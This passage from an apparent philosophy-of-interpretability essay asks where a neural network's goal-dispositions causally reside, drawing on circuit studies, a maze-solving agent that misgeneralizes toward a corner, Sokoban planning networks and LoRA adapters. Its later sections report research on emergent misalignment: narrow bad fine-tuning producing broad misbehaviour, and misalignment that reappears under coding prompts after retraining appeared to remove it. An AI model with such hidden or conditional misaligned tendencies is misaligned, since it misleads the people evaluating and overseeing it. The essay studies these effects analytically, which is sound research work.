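Like the artificial XOR network, trained networks can have more than one sufficient circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small multi-layer perceptrons on functions of true-or-false inputs and enumerated every possible explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, several circuits reproduced a network's behavior without error, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms causally matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

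Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, so Bayat Makou and colleagues (June 2026) extracted circuits repeatedly and compared them. They used five Pythia models, which have public training data and range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, or from all four as a control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, for a total of 75.

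The circuits differed widely, even when the researchers changed only the random sample of prompts. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions from the same band. Yet a circuit from one sample was almost exactly as accurate on another sample from that band. Connections that appeared only for one band also weren't specialized for it. Adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band.

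Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the method makes all circuits look interchangeable. They used six small transformers trained to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on the prompt's first token. Direct ablations had already shown that copying relied on attention heads and memory on MLPs. The method found circuits for the two rules that overlapped little, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

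What the copying circuits share depends on how strictly we define "shared". The connections present in at least three of the five conditions together recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million weights. The connections present in all five recovered much less, especially in the largest model.

| Model | Share of the network's connections in a circuit | Share of a circuit found in all five conditions | Circuit accuracy recovered by that shared part |
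|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 50.7% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 36.4% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 38.9% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 27.2% | 14% |

The looser test, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, hides this decline because it raised the shared part's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model but by 85 in the largest.

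Results were similar on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject. Connections found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in every condition did much worse.

### How tolerance changes the answer

Every test of sufficiency also allows some error, and the amount allowed affects how large the smallest circuit is and how many alternatives it has. When Bayat Makou and colleagues moved their threshold one step up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two to three.

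The clearest example comes from neuroscience. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied simulations of a fly's nervous system based on maps of its wiring. Although these are not trained networks, the question is still which neurons suffice for a behavior. An earlier group had reduced a walking simulation to a circuit of 148 neurons. All but three are input and motor neurons, which the search had to keep.

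Mahdavi and colleagues scored a circuit's loss, meaning how far it falls short of the full simulation, from 0 to 1. The circuit made up of neuron 148 and three others had an average loss of 0.017 over 32 settings of the simulation's parameters, and removing any of the three others made it fail. It was the only circuit of its size that they could certify with a permitted loss of 0.05, but there were alternatives when the limit was 0.10. Removing neuron 1167 raised the loss to 0.912, and putting neuron 86 in its place brought it down to 0.078, which is within the looser limit but not the stricter one.

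The philosophical definition has no explicit tolerance, but describing a manifestation more or less precisely has the same effect as tightening or loosening one. For example, there may be one minimal basis for walking with an exact rhythm but several for walking at all. Goals are usually described loosely, since many different outputs can lead to the same outcome. We should therefore expect a goal to have more rival bases than a narrow behavior does.

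The circuit found also depends on the task. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task, the best circuits they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Of the neurons the search could remove, 11 were in at least one of the two circuits and only 3 were in both. A goal-disposition covers many tasks, so the smallest circuit for one situation may be a poor guide to which components the goal needs in another.

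### Which circuit, if any, is the basis

One response to these rival circuits is that their shared core is the causal basis and the rest is noise from the search. The Pythia results give this some support. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the strictly shared part contained most of the attention heads already known to copy repeated sequences. One kind of head marks each token with the token before it. Another, called an induction head, uses these marks to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

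The part that every circuit shares is not sufficient on its own. In the largest model, it recovers only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, even though it contains the heads easily recognized as the copying mechanism. The majority core, which keeps components found in at least three of the five circuits, does pass the sufficiency test. But the three-of-five threshold is a convention, and the core it produces is another sufficient circuit rather than the part common to all of them. The core's success also depends on setting the activations outside it to values from prompts without the repetition. Replacing those activations with zeros instead reduced accuracy in the larger models to near chance. In the XOR network, the sufficient circuits have no part in common.

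Another response is to accept that a disposition can have several bases at once, as a dam might have two walls, either of which could hold back the water. But if one wall broke, the other would still hold, and rival circuits often don't work this way. In the XOR network, $\{v_2, v_4\}$ doesn't take over when $v_1$ fails. In the Pythia models, removing one circuit's connections and leaving all the others reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to less than half a percent in the other six. If the rest of the network had contained a separate working mechanism, some accuracy should have survived.

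When Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, other heads took over, but these backups replaced only one stage of the process, not the whole circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their results show that several minimal circuits can do the same work, but not that the intact model contains several independent mechanisms.

The basis could also be a more abstract property that the circuits share, such as the algorithm they carry out. This would explain why circuits with different connections behave alike. The algorithm would have to be specific, because "having some circuit that gives the right answer" only restates the disposition. Méloux and colleagues found that even a small network can match several algorithms, so there may again be more than one candidate for the basis. Whether the algorithm determines the network's behavior would also still depend on the rest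 of the network, since other components can override its result.

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer further evidence that the circuits share a computation, but it is weaker than it looks. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt in another. In every model above 70 million weights, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time. But these results come from the layer where copying worked best, which was always late in the network. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case copying it reveals little about how the model computed that answer.

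Finally, pooling all the minimal circuits avoids having to choose among them, but it can miss components that contribute to the output. In the XOR network, the pool is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, which are exactly the components whose removal changes the intact network's output. In the network that outputs $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, however, the pool leaves out $v_2$. For inputs between 0 and 1, $v_1$ and $v_3$ each equal $x$, so each is a minimal circuit on its own, and there are no others. Yet removing $v_2$ from the intact network would double its output, so Lewis's complete cause has to include it.

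## A goal traced to eleven channels in a maze-solving network

Most of the circuits described so far perform a narrow task, such as completing a sentence or copying a sequence. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made an early attempt to locate a goal instead. They studied a network that moves an agent through a maze towards a piece of cheese, and found eleven channels that track the cheese's location. They could often send the agent somewhere else by editing those channels.

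### Two goals in one network

Another group had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and either moves up, down, left or right or stays put. It earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

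When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the network still navigates competently, but towards an outcome its trainers didn't intend. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line.

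The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter even when the number of steps was the same. The network thus has two goal-dispositions, and the layout of the maze affects which one it manifests.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and picked out eleven channels that tracked the cheese. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive values moved when the cheese did.

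The eleven channels were tested with resample ablation, which replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

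The same first step often leads towards both cheese locations, so even a perfect substitution would leave many actions unchanged. The 40% is therefore not a success rate. Judging by the 11%, the channels seem to carry something besides the location, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square.

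| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing them has about 70% as much effect when the location stays the same as when it changes, which is hard to explain if location is nearly all they carry. Mini and colleagues describe these results as somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts.

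### Redirecting the agent

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked past the real cheese to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited position. Sometimes it didn't, just as the unedited agent sometimes fails to go to the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, chose a target square $t$ steps away, and computed

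$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the network makes the correct move $a_i$ at square $s_i$ on the shortest path. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, which allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit to all eleven channels.

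These are figures per step. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete the path without a mistake about 3% of the time. At 0.647, it would do so about 1% of the time. (An agent that takes a wrong step can still turn back and arrive later.)

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. That is plausible, but the crudeness of the edits could also explain part of the gap. The edits set one value in each channel, whereas real cheese produces a pattern of values, and later layers may respond less strongly to a single spike.

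Another experiment changed all 128 channels at once. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. A vector from one maze worked in a second maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the agent's behavior as hiding the cheese.

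Mini and colleagues think subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at one location. A network in that state can still have the disposition to seek cheese. If the subtraction had removed that disposition, cheese anywhere in the maze should have stopped attracting the agent.

### Why the channels are not the whole basis

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". They did not test the eleven channels alone or claim that these channels suffice for cheese-seeking. Any conclusion about whether the channels meet the philosophical condition of sufficiency is therefore an inference from their results.

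Let $f(c, d)$ be the network's move when the eleven channels have the values $c$ and the other 117 have the values $d$. The later layers receive the picture only through these 128 channels, so $c$ and $d$ together determine the move. The edits showed that for some values $c'$,

$$f(c', d) \neq f(c, d).$$

The eleven channels make a difference while the other 117 are working normally. They would be sufficient only if they produced the right move whatever the activations of the other 117 were.

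That is very unlikely, because the right move depends on the walls. If the eleven channels mainly carry the location of the cheese, most of the information about the walls and the agent's own position must reach the later layers through the other 117 channels. Holding those 117 at their averages would probably leave the network with the cheese's location but too little information about the maze to find a route there.

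The later layers must also convert the target location into a move. A follow-up post on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as "go up", "go right" and so on. Following these channels led to the cheese when it was in the top-right block, but when it was elsewhere they often pointed towards the top right instead. The eleven channels can therefore record the cheese's location correctly while the channels nearer the output send the agent to the top-right corner.

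Earlier weights matter too, because they detect cheese in the picture and write its location into the channels. Setting an activation by hand bypasses those weights. If the early layers could no longer detect cheese, the network would have no disposition to seek it, but the edit could still redirect the network.

The competing goal of reaching the top-right corner also affects the outcome. The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the agent's path to that corner. In examples of the resampling experiment, the agent went to the substituted location if it was near the corner, but not if it was far away. On Lewis's account, a complete cause of the agent's reaching the cheese would include whatever keeps the pull of the corner weak enough in that maze.

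Redirecting the agent is closer to moving the cheese than to giving the network a new goal, because none of these edits changed a weight. The edits change the input to the later layers, and the agent reaches the new target only because the rest of the network responds as usual.

### Plans in Sokoban-playing networks

Later studies examined the internals of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks are recurrent, so they keep an internal state from one step to the next. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that one such network, with 1.29 million weights, stores a plan in this state, and that changing the plan changes what the network does. This is evidence of control, meaning that intervening on a component steers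 behavior.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also tested whether they could steer an agent, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to predict how the agent would enter each square and which way it would push a box off it. They then built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the network's state to favor the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in at most about a third of cases. The rest of the network kept running and still had to work out and carry out the remaining moves.

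Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) added a test of necessity in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They sorted a Sokoban network's 96 channels into 59 "path channels", which store future moves, and 37 others. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%. Erasing what the other 37 had stored reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

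The path channels therefore store most of the network's memory. But the test erased only stored values and let every channel recompute its activation from the current picture. A channel that stores nothing may still be essential, so the small effect of erasing the other 37 channels' stored values doesn't show that the network could work without those channels. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't test whether the path channels would be enough on their own.

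They also measured control by trying to make the agent take a different action. Editing the path channels for box and agent movement succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output succeeded 99.7% of the time, although these channels contain only one step of the plan. Control is thus a poor measure of how much of a goal's basis a component contains, since earlier components may have done most of the computation, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example.

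This study also goes further than the maze study in tracing the behavior to weights. Taufeeque and colleagues found small grids of weights, called kernels, that extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Other kernels make competing paths suppress each other. When they set the kernels between two directions to zero in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending kernels by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 puzzle. Because these interventions changed weights, they test the standing basis directly, but they too relied on the rest of the network.

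### Goals and plans in language models

Arghal and colleagues used activation patching to test whether they could control the moves of the language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. They compared pairs of grids in which either the goal or the agent was in a different place. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at all layers always did. The success at all layers is weak evidence about where the goal is in the network, because copying every layer's activations for the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid.

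A model can also contain information about a future output without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright". In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme reliably switched the couplet to that rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked in 63% of attempts at the best layer. The other models had the information at the line break but did not use it there to produce the rhyme.

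Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which recovered about 90% of it. They tested only whether inserting this information controls the model's behavior, and they say further experiments are needed to determine whether the model normally uses it. The same caution applies to the edits in the maze network, though resampling natural activations is better evidence of normal use than setting a value of +5.5 by hand.

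Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tested control, necessity and a limited form of sufficiency. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer coding model, prompts that listed several subtasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They treated the next subtask as the model's current goal and found 122 attention heads that carried it. When they copied these heads' outputs from a prompt in one programming language into a prompt in another, the model usually carried out the first prompt's subtask in the second prompt's language. The heads therefore represent the subtask without determining the exact code.

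To test whether the 122 heads were sufficient, the researchers blocked all the other heads from layer 20 upwards, about 93% of the heads in those layers, from reading the description of the next subtask. The model could still usually carry out the subtask. But the lower layers, the MLPs and attention to the rest of the text were working normally, so the test doesn't show that the 122 heads are enough to write the code. They may be enough to bring the description to the later layers.

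The necessity test showed that the model doesn't depend on those particular heads. Preventing the 122 from reading the description had little effect, but doing the same to a wider set of 250 sharply reduced performance. When the researchers made the wider set read another prompt's list of subtasks, the model switched to that prompt's next subtask about 94% of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and works out what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from token to token. If so, the weights supply only a general disposition to follow whatever instructions are in the prompt, as in the grid experiment, and the basis of that disposition must include whatever reads the instructions, tracks progress and writes the code.

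### Predicting a goal without locating it

The maze network and the Sokoban networks received no written instructions, so their goals must depend on their weights. Reading a goal from weights can still be difficult. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given only the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying a network's task. The paper argues that goals are multiply realizable, meaning that many different sets of weights can produce the same goal. This makes it harder to find a pattern common to many networks, but it is compatible with Lewis's account, which allows the same disposition to have different bases.

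Researchers can sometimes predict a goal without looking at the weights. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek objects of a particular color and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested the agents on pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second, much as the maze network kept heading for the corner.

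Brown and Young didn't intervene on the networks' components, so they didn't test sufficiency, necessity or control. They modeled the agents' preferences with a few variables that change during training, and remarked that the entire set of weights would trivially capture the behavior too. One reason for wanting the causal basis to be small was that it would make behavior easier to predict. Their results weaken that reason, because a few variables can summarize an agent's choices even if the causal basis is spread across most of its network.

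## Dispositions trained into a few weights

Most of the circuits and channels in the earlier experiments were sets of activations, and researchers had to work back from them to the weights. Some kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished network on new examples) make this step unnecessary. They keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of new ones. If the network then has a tendency it lacked before, the new weights are an obvious candidate for its causal basis.

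### Low-rank adapters

The best-known method of this kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A weight matrix $W$ turns the numbers that enter part of a layer into the numbers that leave it. LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thinner matrices, together called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The adapter's rank, $r$, is small. For an input $x$, the adapted matrix gives $Wx + BAx$. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Training changes only $B$ and $A$.

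In a rank-one adapter to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$, $B$ is a single column of 4,096 numbers and $A$ is a single row of 4,096. The adapter therefore has 8,192 numbers, while $W$ has 16,777,216, or 2,048 times as many. By itself, the adapter can only move the output along one line, whatever the input. $Ax$ is one number, which measures how strongly the input $x$ matches one pattern, and the adapter adds $B$ times that number to the output.

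The adapter is small only while it is stored separately. The product $BA$ is another 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to $W$ typically changes every entry. Hu and colleagues note that developers can store the sum $W'$, run the network as usual, and recover $W$ later by subtracting $BA$. But someone who had only $W'$ could not tell which part of each entry came from the adapter.

### Tendencies that adapters produce

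Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that training on narrow bad examples can cause, is the closest thing to a goal in this research. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it with a single rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice and asked the model eight harmless questions. The share of answers that were coherent but misaligned rose sharply.

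*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a shift in a model's general behavioral dispositions rather than a collection of separate errors. That fits the breadth of the behavior, but a goal-disposition also has to favor one kind of outcome. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on bad examples from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to those with the same subject. A model pursuing a harmful outcome would presumably do so whenever a request gave it the chance, although summaries may offer fewer chances than advice. Emergent misalignment is therefore goal-like at most. The other adapters discussed here were trained for tasks,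 simple rules or styles of answering.

An adapter's effect can also depend heavily on a few components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with adapters on its attention and MLP weights. They then replaced the outputs of five attention heads with the outputs that the same heads give in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the version trained on financial advice, from 41.7% to 11.1% for extreme sports, and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. (The test used only nine prompts.)

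The reverse test copied the five heads' outputs from each misaligned version into the original model. This moved the original model's activations between 22% and 52% of the way to the misaligned version's, measured along a direction associated with misalignment. The five heads thus account for much, but not all, of the difference between the models.

### Explaining a contrast

When an adapted model gives reckless financial advice and the original doesn't, the adapter explains the difference, because the two models are otherwise the same. But the adapter alone doesn't explain the advice. To give any advice, the model has to process the question, draw on information about investments and produce grammatical sentences, all of which the original could already do. Setting $W$ to zero throughout the network and keeping only the adapters would leave no competent behavior. Lewis's complete cause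 therefore has to include whatever $W$ contributes.

An older experiment supports the same point with a subset of the original weights. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied the new values of at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, into the pretrained model. This "grafting" recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance, but it depended on the pretrained values of the other weights. When they looked for a set of weights that would work with all the others at zero, even sets containing 90% of the weights failed.

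In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) replaced LoRA with one trained vector per layer, which they added to the activations in the same way for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 74.6% with these vectors, 74.5% with rank-eight LoRA and 62.0% with neither. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors together contained about 40,000 numbers, while the LoRA adapter contained 9.2 million.

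A vector that is the same for every question cannot determine which answer is right for a particular question. As Gröger and colleagues note, the frozen model computes every difference between the answers to two inputs. The vector is still part of the cause, just as the constant outputs of a circuit's complement were, but a goal-disposition depends on computation that varies with the situation, and the original weights perform that computation.

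The effect of training isn't always concentrated so heavily in one part. Gröger and colleagues also split the effect of trained LoRA adapters into a part that was constant across inputs and a part that varied. The constant part alone kept 88% of the gain for traits such as answering in a given language or persona, but 74% for arbitrary rules that the original model could not have contained, such as a made-up lookup table.

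The adapter also had to contribute more when the base model had little training. After OLMo-2-7B had trained on 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make it write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. So the share of a new tendency's basis that lies in the adapter depends on what the base model can already do.

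### The adapter as the whole basis

Someone who locates the causal basis in the adapter could reply that a causal basis is whatever makes the difference between having a disposition and lacking it. We identify the basis of a glass's fragility partly by comparing the glass with things that don't break. Developers often run many adapters on one base model, and the shared weights $W$ explain none of the differences between the resulting models. Subtracting $BA$ also removes the disposition, since it restores the original model exactly.

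This view is right about how the model acquired the tendency and how to undo it, but it conflicts with the definition of a causal basis, which must be sufficient, together with the stimulus, to produce the behavior. The microstructure that distinguishes a glass from a steel bar meets this condition, because together with the blow it is enough to make the glass break. An adapter is more like a notch filed in a glass rod so that it will snap when bent. The notch explains why this rod snaps and an unmarked one doesn't, but a copper rod with the same notch would still bend. The basis of the glass rod's tendency to snap therefore also includes the brittleness of the glass.

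A second difficulty comes from Lewis's assumption that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. Suppose one developer reaches $W'$ by merging an adapter into $W$, and another reaches $W'$ by training all the weights together. The two networks are duplicates, but only the first had an adapter. If the adapter were the whole basis of the disposition, the second network would have the same disposition on a different basis, or on none, even though the two networks are internally identical.

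What makes the difference also depends on the comparison, as in Mackie's account. If we compare the adapted model with an untrained network that has the same adapter, the difference in competence is due to $W$. A defender who replied that a basis is always relative to a comparison would give up the idea that a basis is sufficient in every object that has it.

### Adapters confined to different layers

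If the adapter isn't the whole basis, its position in the network might still indicate which original weights it relies on. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, July 2026) compared adapters in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One adapter covered all 32 layers, and the others each covered eight early, middle or late layers.

In one part of the study, the researchers taught the model 25 rules about when to act, with ten training examples each. For example, if a request for an email names no recipient, the model should ask for one. If the request is for a thank-you email to Maya, the model should report that the rule doesn't apply. The researchers measured how often the model chose the right action, both on prompts like the training examples and in less familiar situations, and how often it correctly withheld the action. The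 table gives averages over three training runs.

| Layers with an adapter | Right action | Right action in less familiar situations | Action correctly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Early | 84.1% | 88.2% | 73.1% |
| Middle | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Late | 93.1% | 87.6% | 64.2% |

Late layers were best for learning the action, and middle layers were best for learning when to withhold it. The second result is stronger, because middle layers beat late layers by 21.6 percentage points at withholding, while late layers led by only 5.1 points at acting. Middle layers also did better at withholding in all five model families tested, by 10 to 25 points. The middle-layer adapter was somewhat more cautious in general, wrongly withholding the action in 9.3% of the cases that called for it, compared with 4.2% for the late-layer adapter.

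A plausible explanation is that a late adapter can use only what the frozen layers before it have computed, and few layers remain to combine that information with the new rule. A disposition to ask for missing information includes not asking when nothing is missing, so the middle and late adapters gave the same base model different dispositions. But the model learned most of the action with an adapter in any of the three places. The location of the trained weights therefore doesn't settle where the tendency's basis is, and Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading their results as evidence of separate modules. The model was also trained on simple rules with fixed answers, not goals.

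### Moving an adapter to another model

An adapter alone is not sufficient for a tendency, because it often can't be attached to a different base model. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an adapter with 17.4 million weights for Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion. A newer base model has fewer layers, most of them with a different kind of attention, and a different vocabulary, so the old adapter's matrices don't fit. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) gives a way to convert adapters between model families without retraining, but the result is a new set of weights fitted to the new base.

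An adapter fitted to a new base may not have the same effect there. *LoRA-X* (2025) reports that in image generators, ordinary adapters lost a visual style when moved to another base, while adapters designed for transfer kept it. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on a test of general knowledge, then trained the base model further on scientific papers, product reviews and news. The old adapter always did worse on the updated base than on the original, but still better than no adapter.

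In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) studied how this depends on the distance between models. They gave five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B the same fine-tuning in mathematics, then added each checkpoint's weight changes to the other checkpoints. They transferred the changes to all the weights, not just a low-rank adapter. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems for the third and fifth checkpoints.

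| Weight changes added | Third checkpoint | Fifth checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| From the first | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| From the second | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| From the third | 60.4% | 70.3% |
| From the fourth | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| From the fifth | 24.0% | 75.5% |

The weight changes from the first checkpoint raised its accuracy from 13.2% to 45.1% but cut the fifth checkpoint's from 65.5% to 19.6%. Changes from a closely related network worked well, which suggests that weight changes are sufficient to create the ability only when the base weights are in a suitable range.

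These transfer results all concern tasks or styles. The nearest evidence for a goal-like tendency comes from moving a direction in the activations between models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a direction linked to emergent misalignment from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that pretraining had already built part of the mechanism that turns this direction into misaligned answers.

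### Training the model further

A developer can also keep the adapter and change what surrounds it. Suppose someone merges a misaligned adapter into the base and trains a second adapter, $B_2A_2$, on good examples. The matrix becomes

$$W + BA + B_2A_2.$$

The first adapter remains intact, so if the misalignment disappears, $BA$ was not sufficient for it. Askin and colleagues found that further training on good examples usually reduced misalignment to near zero, even when the examples came from a different task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress it.

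Some of this apparent fragility may come from the training data. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

Further training can also suppress a tendency in most situations without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a misaligned version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but misalignment returned on two of them when a coding instruction came first. To find out whether further training has removed a tendency, a developer therefore has to test the model on prompts that resemble the original bad examples.

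## How much of the network a complete basis includes

An adapter can stay in place while further training suppresses the tendency it produced, and a circuit can keep all its weights while the rest of the network overrides it. In both cases, something outside the adapter or circuit contributes to the behavior, and the simplest way to include everything that contributes is to count every weight as part of the basis.

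### The case for the whole weight set

The weights and the input fix the output, so no other part of the network could be the missing B′ in Lewis's argument. The whole weight set is therefore always complete, and finding it requires no experiment. A claim about a circuit can fail because researchers chose the wrong ablation, too few prompts or too loose a tolerance, but none of these affects a claim about all the weights. The whole weight set is also unique, whereas a network may contain several minimal circuits.

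Lewis's analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* holds only the causal basis, B, fixed. If B is the whole weight set, the network's activations can still change. His remark about a glass that cannot change at all counts against an analysis that holds the glass's whole intrinsic character fixed, so it doesn't rule out the whole weight set as the basis.

The remark would matter for a network that keeps training while in use. If such a network pursued a goal partly by learning, requiring all its weights to stay the same would prevent the behavior, much as a glass couldn't break if its structure had to stay the same.

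### One basis for every disposition

The whole weight set is the same for every disposition a network has, so citing it as the causal basis doesn't distinguish the maze network's attraction to cheese from its attraction to the top-right corner. If further training removed the attraction to cheese but not the attraction to the corner, the whole weight set would have changed, but that change wouldn't explain why only the attraction to cheese disappeared.

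A defender could correctly reply that different dispositions may share a basis, since the 1982 definition allows this. In a metal, for example, the same freely moving electrons underlie the conduction of both heat and electricity. But physicists discovered that these two dispositions share a basis, whereas the whole weight set would be the common basis of any two dispositions in any network, regardless of how the network works.

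The whole weight set also includes any idle weights, which, like the blueness of the glass, contribute nothing to the effect. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate about how specific a cause should be, gives a similar example. Black holes exist whenever a trained pigeon pecks at a red target, but they don't help cause the pecking.

### More detail than the behavior needs

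Even when a weight contributes, its exact value may not matter. For example, a ReLU neuron, which turns negative numbers into 0, might have no bias, a single incoming weight of 3 and a single outgoing weight of 4. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing one would leave the neuron's effect on the next layer unchanged.

| | Original neuron | Rescaled neuron |
|---|---|---|
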